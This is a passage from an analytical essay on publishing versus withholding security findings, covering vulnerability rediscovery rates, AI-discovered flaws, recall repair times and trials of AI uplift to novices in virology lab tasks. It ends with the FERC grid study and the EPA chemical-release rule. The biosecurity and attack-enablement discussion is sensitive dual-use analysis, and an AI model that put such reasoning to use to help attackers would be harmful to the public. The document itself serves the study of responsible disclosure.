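If the evaluator keeps the weakness secret, the system is exposed only after attackers rediscover it. Suppose they do so at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that they still haven't found it after *T* years is e^(−*rT*), and the average time before either rediscovery or repair is (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*. Subtracting this safe period from the repair time gives:

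expected exposed time if secret = *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

*T* usually differs between the two formulas, because publication puts pressure on owners and brings in more people to help. The table shows three cases. Its last column is for an evaluator who tells only the people who can make the repair, assuming they finish as quickly as they would after publication.

| Case | *r* | Repair time if public | Repair time if secret | Exposed if public | Exposed if secret | Exposed if only repairers know |
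|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5 | 0.1 years | 2 years | 0.1 years | 0.74 years | Under a day |
| Physical plant | 0.05 | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Physical plant, faster rediscovery | 0.5 | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years | 6.0 years | 3.2 years |

If the only choice is between publication and secrecy, the evaluator should publish the software flaw and keep the plant's weakness secret. Secrecy would delay the software repair by almost two years, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw in that time. Publishing the plant's weakness would shorten its repair by three years, but it guarantees that attackers know about the weakness for the five years the repair would still take.

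The answer for the plant reverses when *r* rises to 0.5, even though the plant and its repair haven't changed. With these repair times, the two policies are equal at an *r* of about 0.3, or a 26 percent chance that attackers find the weakness within a year. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the true chance is 5 percent or 40 percent therefore can't tell which policy is better.

Telling only the repairers beats both alternatives in every row if they work just as fast without publicity. It can still be better if they are somewhat slower. A private repair of the plant could take about 16 years at the low rate of rediscovery, or just under seven at the high rate, before immediate publication would have been better. People who disagree about publication may therefore be disagreeing about whether private notice gets repairs done, and the nuclear industry's response to the revised threat list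 suggests that sometimes it doesn't. An evaluator can put more pressure on repairers by setting a publication date in advance.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It counts every exposed year as equally bad, although a few skilled attackers are less dangerous than thousands of unskilled ones with working code. It assumes attackers can use a published finding at once, which exaggerates the harm of publishing something that is hard to apply. It also ignores temporary protections, such as taking a pump off the network until it is replaced, which defenders can use only if they know about the weakness.

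Secrets also leak. If knowledge of the plant's weakness leaks at a rate of 0.1 per year and the rediscovery rate is 0.05, the combined rate is 0.15, and the expected exposure under full secrecy rises from 1.4 years to 3.3. Private notice can increase this risk because each additional person who knows the secret could reveal it.

### How often others find the same weakness

Nearly all measurements of rediscovery come from software. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* with the research organization RAND. It studied zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, using records of exploits from a private group that developed them. According to Clary (2017) in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, they examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. For a given collection of flaws, the chance of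 independent discovery was 5.7 percent within a year. CyberScoop reported 0.87 percent after 90 days and 40 percent after 14 years.

A 5.7 percent chance in one year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.06, far below the 0.5 in the software example. At that rate, keeping the software flaw secret for two years leads to 0.11 years of expected exposure, compared with 0.1 years for publishing it, so publishing loses most of its advantage. Clary similarly argued that the US government might have good reasons to disclose few of its zero-days.

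The rediscovery rate is uncertain, partly because the sample was small and came from a single group, whose members may have specialized in flaws that other people rarely look for. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when a flaw became public, so they would have missed an attacker who found one and used it quietly. On the other hand, Clary points out that rival intelligence agencies may search in different places, so the public rediscovery rate could overstate how often they find the same flaws. The study also doesn't cover theft, even though outsiders had recently obtained hacking tools from American intelligence agencies.

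Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted a representative of Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox browser flaw to a law-enforcement customer. The representative thought the average was closer to one year and the maximum three. This was an impression from experience, but the representative had a commercial reason to know how long zero-days last.

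A few months later, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, July 2017) reported higher rates, with independent finders discovering 15 to 20 percent of flaws at least twice within a year. The study counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, including many in Chrome, Firefox and Android. A hostile blog post, *Did not ever look at the data* (2017), said the figures could not be right and blamed fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input until something breaks.

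The critic had a point. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged that Google's automated testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates, and that others were repeat reports from the same person. They also withdrew their estimate of how many of the government's secret flaws others were rediscovering, calling it a thought experiment. In the corrected version, Herr and colleagues counted only duplicates from two different parties. The overall duplicate rate among about 2,600 flaws fell to 12.7 percent, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins had found a rate of just under 8 percent.

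The two research teams probably measured different kinds of flaws. People report flaws to Google and Mozilla as they find them, so the sample includes flaws that several people are likely to notice. A professional group that keeps its exploits for years has reason to prefer obscure ones. An evaluator would therefore learn more from asking how hard a particular weakness was to find than from looking up an average.

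Rediscovery also comes in bursts. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. Part of this may be an artifact, because nobody can rediscover a flaw in the current version once programmers have fixed it. But people may also find the same flaw at about the same time because they are examining new code or using a new tool. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for about two years until two teams found it within days of each other. A constant *r* does not capture this pattern. An evaluator who found a weakness with a newly available tool should expect others to find it soon, even if nobody had noticed it for decades.

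### What AI has changed

Capable AI models are a new tool of this kind, and many people have them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had found the attack with their model Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, took the model 60 hours to find, and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half.

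Publishing the weakness was an easy decision because HAWK was still experimental, as Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) noted, and no production system depended on it. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The case is more worrying as evidence about *r*. Experts had reviewed HAWK for years without finding the weakness, which once would have suggested that attackers wouldn't find it soon either. One case can't show how much rediscovery rates have risen, but evaluators can no longer rely on that kind of track record.

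The danger was more immediate with PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, its developers had to fix two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). The developers had planned to announce the flaws and release the patches together, but the details leaked a day early (Poireault, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, 2026).

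Arghire (2026) wrote in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. Amazon recorded one four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That attempt seems to have come before the public leak, so someone had either rediscovered a flaw or heard about it privately. Both possibilities count toward *r* in the timing model, and in this case the secret didn't last until the planned date.

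The patch was harder to roll out than the software example suggests. InfoQ described operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. Even so, nobody had reported mass exploitation by October 26, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.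 This suggests that many victims could have protected themselves with measures that were already public.

AI lowers both edges of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. More attackers can discover a weakness themselves and so gain less from publication, which favors publishing. But more beginners can also turn a published description into an attack, which favors withholding. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. In the timing model, faster rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure, but only if disclosure speeds up the repair. AI can help programmers write a patch in hours, but it can do much less for an owner who has to order new equipment and shut down a plant to install it.

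## What changes when the harm is physical?

The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor by changing one program, but someone has to fix each vulnerable lock or pacemaker individually. Publishing a physical weakness is riskier because repairs are slow and nobody can undo an injury. But a physical attack usually takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so many people who read about a weakness may still be unable to use it.

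### Repairs that take months or years

Matt Blaze of AT&T Labs published the master-key weakness in 2003. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) warned that in most buildings with master-keyed locks, someone who had held a key to one door could gain access to all the others. Owners who gave up master keys could keep the ordinary keys in a locked cabinet. Others could buy one of the few lock designs without the weakness, or divide a building into separate systems so that an intruder would get into fewer rooms.

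Blaze published the lock weakness because many attackers probably knew about it already, even though repairs would be slow and most owners had no cheap one available. At first Blaze told only locksmiths, police and security specialists, but after some months there were signs that the details were circulating among criminals. Several correspondents said that locksmiths and criminals had long passed similar techniques around as folklore, and Blaze (2003) described the discovery as a rediscovery in *Keep it secret, stupid!* By then, secrecy mainly kept the weakness from the tenants and building managers who were exposed to it.

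Repair times are better documented for cars, because US carmakers must report their progress on recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years to fix security weaknesses in their radios, according to *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*. The recall followed news that security researchers had hacked a Jeep Cherokee and sent it off a highway near St. Louis, as *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking* recounts.

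The remedy was a software update. The table shows its progress, based on NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). For comparison, the table also includes figures from NHTSA (2016) on another Fiat Chrysler recall, which covered about 4 million vehicles with air bags that could rupture. The company began notifying owners about the air bags in June 2015 and about the radios in August.

| Date of report | Vehicles remedied in the hacking recall | Share | Share remedied in the air bag recall |
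|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% | 7% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% | 15% |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% | 19% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% | 26% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% | 30% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 98% | – |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% | – |

If the number of repairs rose steadily between reports, the update took five or six months to reach the average vehicle. Almost two years after the recall began, about 19,000 vehicles were still on the road without the update or had been scrapped, stolen or exported. The true figures are probably a little worse, because NHTSA's total also includes vehicles that needed no remedy and vehicles that went back into inventory.

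The air bag recall went much more slowly, probably because dealers had to fit new parts. The company also failed to reach the owners of 407,078 of those vehicles, compared with 2,576 in the hacking recall. A faulty air bag is an accidental defect, so publicity could only help. But a vulnerability that required new hardware in 4 million cars might take just as long to repair, and attackers would know about it from the time it was published.

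Fiat Chrysler also had a faster partial remedy. According to *NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, the company had the wireless carrier close the open cellular connection that gave outsiders access to the vehicles. The carrier may not have done this for every vehicle, and other ways in remained, but it could make the change from its own network without waiting for a million owners to visit a dealer. The timing model left out central measures like this one, and an evaluator should find out whether anyone can take one before publishing a physical weakness.

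Pacemakers are harder to repair because they are inside patients. *Adoption of Blockchain in Health Care* notes that Abbott recalled 465,000 pacemakers in the United States and 280,000 abroad in 2017 because an attacker could have tampered with their programming. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by the weakness, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*. Abbott issued new firmware, the software built into a device, to remedy the weakness, and patients had to visit a clinic to get it.

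*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25 percent of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Abbott (2019) reported that doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 devices in 24 months. That total includes implanted defibrillators, which suggests that at most a little over half of the recalled pacemakers had been updated about two years after the recall.

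Some of the delay was deliberate. CSANZ, the professional society for cardiologists in Australia and New Zealand, advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution and told doctors to discuss the risk of the update with their patients. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, it advised installing the update only where temporary pacing was available. A patient could reasonably decline the update, since it carried some risk and nobody was known to have carried out the attack. Here a public warning protects people less than it would for a flaw in ordinary software, though attackers learn just as much from it.

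Controllers in power stations and chemical plants are probably harder to update than cars. Many run day and night, so operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and they must be sure the update won't cause an accident.

Some weaknesses can't be repaired. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that vaccines for some viruses have been very difficult to develop, and there is still none for HIV. If nobody can make a vaccine or treatment for a pathogen, publishing research that would help someone produce the pathogen loses one of the main ways it could protect people. If scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly, the same publication might do more good than harm. Shevlane and Dafoe also mention drone attacks on oil facilities, which had no cheap and effective remedy in 2020, when they wrote. A drone can approach from many directions and hit many points, so the owner can't just block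 its path.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire explained the value of secrecy with a pit, covered by leaves, on the path to a house. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. But one who escapes, or sees a companion fall, will step around it next time and can tell other people where it is. Hidden defenses therefore work much better against a first attack than against repeated ones. This is why Swire thinks secrecy fails sooner for computers, where attackers also share what they learn.

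In this invented example, 20 percent of attacks succeed when attackers don't know about a hidden defense, and 80 percent succeed when they do. After the first attack, every attacker knows about it.

| | Expected successes if the defense is public | Expected successes if it starts out secret | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | 0.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Ten attacks | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.5% |

Secrecy prevents an average of 0.6 successful attacks in both rows. That makes little difference to a website that is attacked every day, but a great deal to a chemical plant where one successful attack could poison a town.

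Physical attacks are more often first attempts than computer attacks are. An intruder at a plant risks arrest or death, while someone who fails to break into a computer may face no consequences. A physical attempt may also use up materials that are hard to replace, and it alerts the owner, who can add guards or change the layout. Because plants differ, what an intruder learns at one may be of little use at another.

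Attackers can sometimes retry or practice a physical attack at little risk, however. The master-key attack left no evidence, so an intruder who failed had little to fear from trying again. Anyone can also buy a mass-produced car or medical device and practice on it for months, so the first attack a hospital sees may come from someone who has already discovered the device's hidden features. Hiding features is therefore weak protection for mass-produced devices. Someone who wants to attack a particular substation can't easily buy a copy to practice on. Owners of unusual installations therefore have more to lose when an evaluator publishes details of their defenses, because attackers can learn those details without risking a failed attempt.

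Defenders can regain some of the advantage they have against a first attack by changing their defenses. Swire suggested digging several pits, or filling in old ones and digging new ones at unpredictable times, so that even a perfect map from the last attack would be useless. An owner who expects a finding to become public can change patrol times or alarm settings before it does, though moving a transformer would be much more expensive.

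Swire also distinguished between pits and hidden cameras. Intruders discover a pit once one of them falls in, but they can come and go without noticing a camera. Secrecy about surveillance can therefore last through many attacks, as long as the defenders don't reveal what they have seen. This is another reason to guard a record of what a detector misses more closely than the details of a barrier that intruders would discover on their first visit.

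Defenders learn from attacks too. In Swire's example, trespassers start testing the ground with sticks, and the owner responds by building a pit with a stronger cover. When the harm is physical, people may die in each attack, so defenders shouldn't rely on learning from many of them. Defenders can learn some of the same lessons from a planned test without the injuries, which makes safety evaluation more valuable for a chemical plant than for an ordinary website. For the same reason, an owner who keeps the defenses secret should pay people to attack them privately.

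### What an attacker needs besides a finding

A physical attack requires more than knowledge, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much of what an attacker needs is in a publication. If most findings about physical systems supply only a small part of what an attacker needs, evaluators can publish more of them than they might expect given how slowly such systems are repaired.

Biologists have tested this with AI models, which can answer a beginner's technical questions far better than a textbook. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But nobody knew whether beginners could turn such answers into successful experiments.

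*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

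Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five proxy tasks, which were harmless but required skills similar to those needed for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

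The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

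The AI group did better on some narrower measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

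The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing that the main comparison was uninformative, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

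The comparison was weak because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

For an evaluator deciding whether to publish, the internet group's results may be more informative than the comparison between groups. Its members had a working laboratory, eight weeks and nearly everything on the public web except AI, yet 71 of the 76 failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate steps into one procedure, none of which the trial required. But the trial's participants were students and other volunteers working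 in half-day sessions, and a determined attacker could spend years on the problem.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills more easily from a demonstration than from text. If so, an evaluator who removes the written method from a report but releases a video of the test may disclose the more useful of the two.

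An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorized its release. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board.

### How strong is the skill barrier?

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and some failures that looked like clumsy laboratory work came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a new analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The analysis covered the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand.

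Practical skill looked like the main obstacle in Hong and colleagues' results partly because they had counted many people who requested wrong materials along with the right ones. They recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, and 12 of them, or 21 percent, succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used the correct materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent.

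The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, choosing materials requires no physical work, so AI models can do it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts, and they expect that future trials could find a larger effect.

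In another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) question the skill barrier more broadly. They think the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, is commonly used to lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. By their estimate, learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but think security specialists rely too much on inexperience with the basics.

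The trial supports part of this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Very few people completed the whole sequence, however, which suggests that learnable steps can still be a serious obstacle when a person has to get all of them right.

Later trials provide little evidence of how much newer models help in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares the published studies. The other laboratory trials it covers date from 2025 and had only eight and ten participants. It also covers a 2026 study of 57 novices who worked only on computers, in which people with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate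 than people with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that the AI developer ran before releasing Beam, its new model. Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The trial had no internet-only group and no laboratory work, so it couldn't show how much either model helped or whether any plan would have succeeded. At the time, Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

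Even a large effect in the laboratory might raise the danger less than its size suggests. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it makes sense if attackers would still face other obstacles.

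### Findings that supply the missing piece

When an attack needs several things at once, the danger of a finding depends on which of them attackers already have. Suppose an attack requires knowledge of a weakness, materials, equipment and skill. An outsider with an independent 10 percent chance of having each one has a 0.01 percent chance of having all four. Publishing the weakness raises that to 0.1 percent. For an employee who already has the other three but only a 10 percent chance of knowing about the weakness, publication raises the chance of having all four from 10 percent to 100 percent.

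Both chances rise tenfold, but the employee's rises by 90 percentage points and the outsider's by less than 0.1 percentage points. The most sensitive physical findings are therefore those that supply the one thing attackers still lack, especially if defenders can't repair the weakness soon. Blaze's finding was close to this extreme. Many people already held an ordinary key to a building with a master-key system, the attack took little skill, and the materials were easy to get, so most of these people lacked only the knowledge that it could be done.

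A group that has a laboratory and a general plan for causing harm but keeps failing at one step may get more help from a troubleshooting note than from a paper announcing a new danger. A working tool can replace skill, and a cheaper procedure can replace equipment. An evaluator who removes the description of a weakness from a report but leaves in such details may still give the group what it lacks.

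The danger of publishing a detail also depends on what each attacker already has. A hostile state may have the equipment and experts but not know about a particular weakness, while an employee may know the site well but not how to defeat its alarm. Before publishing a detail, the evaluator has to consider which groups have everything else they need. The number of potential readers is a poor guide to the danger, because most of them lack several of the requirements.

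Attackers can also gain what they lacked when a finding was published. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that run them. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and replenish its supplies, and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved no cells or animals and didn't test whether a novice could use the laboratory for anything dangerous. But Turner notes that automated laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. If an evaluator publishes a finding because few people have the skill to use it, the evaluator can't withdraw it when machines begin to supply that skill.

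## What is lost when findings about power grids and chemical plants are restricted?

Grids and chemical plants are slow to repair, and an attack on either could injure many people, so governments have reason to restrict findings about their weakest points. But restrictions also keep those findings from some of the people who could prevent or limit the harm. Official records from two American cases, one about electrical substations and the other about chemical releases, show what the government withheld, from whom, and why.

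### A study of the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the reliability of the US power grid. In early 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, asked the staff to identify the country's most critical substations, where transmission lines meet and equipment changes the voltage, and to simulate what would happen if they failed. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), Wellinghoff then asked for scenarios in which the whole grid would collapse, and he received them in April.

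Wellinghoff told the investigators that he wanted to check two earlier reports, from 1981 and 2012, on the country's readiness for sabotage and other long power emergencies. He thought the study confirmed that attacks on a few sites could do widespread damage, and he wanted utilities to see it so that they would improve security. The staff who made the study hadn't expected anyone outside FERC to see it. One senior official wrote that it "actually approximates and optimizes attacks" and would serve as "a very nice road map" for someone planning them. In the attacker-defender model, the staff had solved the attacker's part of the problem for the entire country.

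A senior official suggested showing utilities generic simulations instead, but Wellinghoff refused. The staff said he did let them treat the study as Critical Energy Infrastructure Information, a category that requires locked storage and nondisclosure agreements. From June to October 2013, he and the staff briefed utilities, federal officials and congressional staff. The investigators received 106 signed agreements, 103 of them from industry, but some of the federal officials and congressional staff had not signed one. They also found that someone had taken parts of the study out of the building on a portable device and a personal laptop without permission.

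Reporters requested the study in early 2014, and FERC refused to release it. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported the study's most alarming result anyway. According to *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (Physics Today, 2014), an attack on as few as nine of the country's 45,000 transmission substations could cause a nationwide blackout. *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid* (Kuckro, 2015) added that the blackout could last weeks or months.

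Cheryl LaFleur, by then FERC's acting chairman, told a Senate committee that publishing such material "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility." In April the DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, issued an alert because two experts authorized to classify information had told his office that the study might contain national secrets. FERC gathered the documents and moved them to a locked room.

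The number nine doesn't identify any substation, but it gave potential attackers reason to think a small operation might be enough, and everyone else reason to think the grid was close to collapse. Neither group could tell from the number what assumptions the staff had made to reach it.

FERC asked for a formal ruling in July 2014, and on August 11 the DOE decided that the study was unclassified. In explaining the decision, its classifiers pointed out that the scenarios assumed peak output from the power stations involved, the failure of every safety system, and no ability to restore the lost substations. Even then, they wrote, the grid would split into "islands of power" rather than go dark everywhere. After seeing more information, the two experts who had prompted the alert agreed that the simulations weren't classified.

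Friedman noticed that FERC had described the same scenarios in two ways. In 2013, according to some staff, its presentations depicted potentially devastating effects on the grid. In 2014, when FERC wanted a ruling, it told the classifiers that the scenarios were hypothetical and drew on public documents. Friedman concluded that the ruling had left the study "of questionable value." Wellinghoff didn't accept this kind of criticism. Kuckro reported that, in an interview, Wellinghoff disputed the claim that attacks on a few substations couldn't take down the grid.

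Engineers at the utilities may have questioned the assumptions during the private briefings. But the inspector general's report quoting the classifiers' objections came out almost a year after the headline about nine substations. Publishing the whole study would have let outside engineers check it, but it would also have shown attackers which substations to target. A reviewer with access to the study and no stake in the result could have tested the assumptions in 2013 without publishing anything, roughly as the classifiers did in 2014.

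### Why officials avoided classifying it

Officials discussed or questioned whether the study was classified at least four times between July 2013 and April 2014 without getting a formal decision, partly because FERC had no authority to classify information itself and wasn't sure that the DOE could do it on FERC's behalf. FERC's lawyers also warned that, because private companies own much of the grid, many company officials would need security clearances before they could see a classified study. Specialists at FERC, the DOE and the Department of Homeland Security thought that classification would stop them from telling utilities about the weaknesses, and so from pressing for repairs.

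Friedman replied that the government already had ways to share secrets with companies. It could grant clearances to utility employees after background checks and set up agreements for handling the material. He thought these methods could have protected the study and still given utilities access to it.

Classifying the findings would have slowed repairs, because clearances take time and a company can't easily ask an engineer without one to plan the work. But the category that FERC used instead offered weak protection. The DOE Office of Inspector General confirmed that there was apparently no penalty for disclosure of "sensitive" unclassified information by people who had left the government or never worked for it. FERC was therefore relying on the discretion of more than a hundred people.

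It is hard to tell whether the private briefings led to repairs. On March 7, 2014, nine months after the briefings began, FERC ordered the industry's standards organization to draft mandatory rules for physical security within 90 days. The rules would require owners to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them and carry out plans to protect them. The briefings may have helped prompt the order, but it could also have been a response to an April 2013 attack in which gunmen disabled a substation without causing a blackout, or to the national press coverage of FERC's analysis that was under way by February 2014.

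The order showed that utilities could act without a national ranking. Each owner had to identify its own critical facilities, and LaFleur expected some owners to have none. A utility needs to know about its own substations and how they affect its neighbors' systems, but an attacker looking for the best target would want the whole ranking.

In the grid case, only a few people could protect the equipment, and FERC knew who they were. They lost little when the study was restricted, as long as somebody briefed them. A chemical plant's neighbors are much harder to reach through briefings.

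### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

In 1984, a chemical release in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,000 people. Congress responded with laws in 1986 and 1990, and in 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required about 15,000 sites with large amounts of certain chemicals to file risk management plans. In each plan, the site's operator had to describe at least one hypothetical release, estimate how far it would spread and how many people lived within that distance, and identify the kinds of buildings and parks there. The operator didn't have to estimate how likely the release was.

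EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that the agency chose to rely partly on public plans to make companies reduce their risks, instead of imposing new requirements for specific safety measures. For many sites that already followed other safety rules, preparing the scenarios and the public plan may have been the only significant new obligation. Withholding the scenarios therefore weakened the safety rule.

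The EPA had intended to post the plans online. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for American sites to attack. The EPA agreed to post the plans without the scenarios, but a freedom-of-information request could still have forced it to release the full database in electronic form.

In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which blocked such requests for at least a year. It also required the government to assess how far posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how far making them public would encourage companies to prevent accidents. The government had until August 2000 to write a rule that minimized the combined danger from accidental and deliberate releases.

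### Two assessments without numbers

The Department of Justice assessed the risk of crime and found that the scenarios would help someone choose a target or make a release more harmful. It also found that nobody had yet assembled comparable information for the whole country in one convenient place. No one had succeeded in causing such a release in the United States, although police had stopped two recent plots.

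The EPA assessed the benefits and concluded that publishing the plans, including the scenarios, would probably reduce accidents significantly. Companies had reported about 1,900 serious accidents from mid-1994 to mid-1999. These killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter.

Neither the Department of Justice nor the EPA put a number on the effect of publication, and several critics called this a fundamental flaw. The agencies replied in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), that they had had little time and no clear basis for estimating the probability of an accident or an attack, and that they couldn't measure the effect of scenarios the public hadn't yet seen. They chose caution partly because a deliberate release would probably do more damage than an accidental one. They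 also argued that the added danger would begin at once, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on the missing numbers. Thirty-three deaths in five years is 6.6 a year. If publicity would have prevented a tenth of them, or 0.66 deaths a year, and a successful attack would have killed 1,000 people, the break-even point is an increase of about one in 1,500 in the annual chance of such an attack. Above that, publication would have caused more deaths than it prevented. An estimate of one in 500 would therefore have favored withholding the scenarios, while an estimate of one in 5,000 would have favored publishing them, and two foiled plots were too little evidence to show which was right. The calculation leaves out injuries, evacuations and property damage, but including them wouldn't make the chance of an attack any easier to estimate.

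### Reading rooms and an address lookup

The rule of August 2000 was meant to let people learn about a few plants without letting anyone build a national database. It required at least 50 federal reading rooms around the country. Visitors had to show government-issued photo identification and sign in. They could then read the scenarios and take notes, but not make photocopies. Each person could see the scenarios for up to ten sites a month, anywhere in the country, plus all those that affected the area where they lived or worked.

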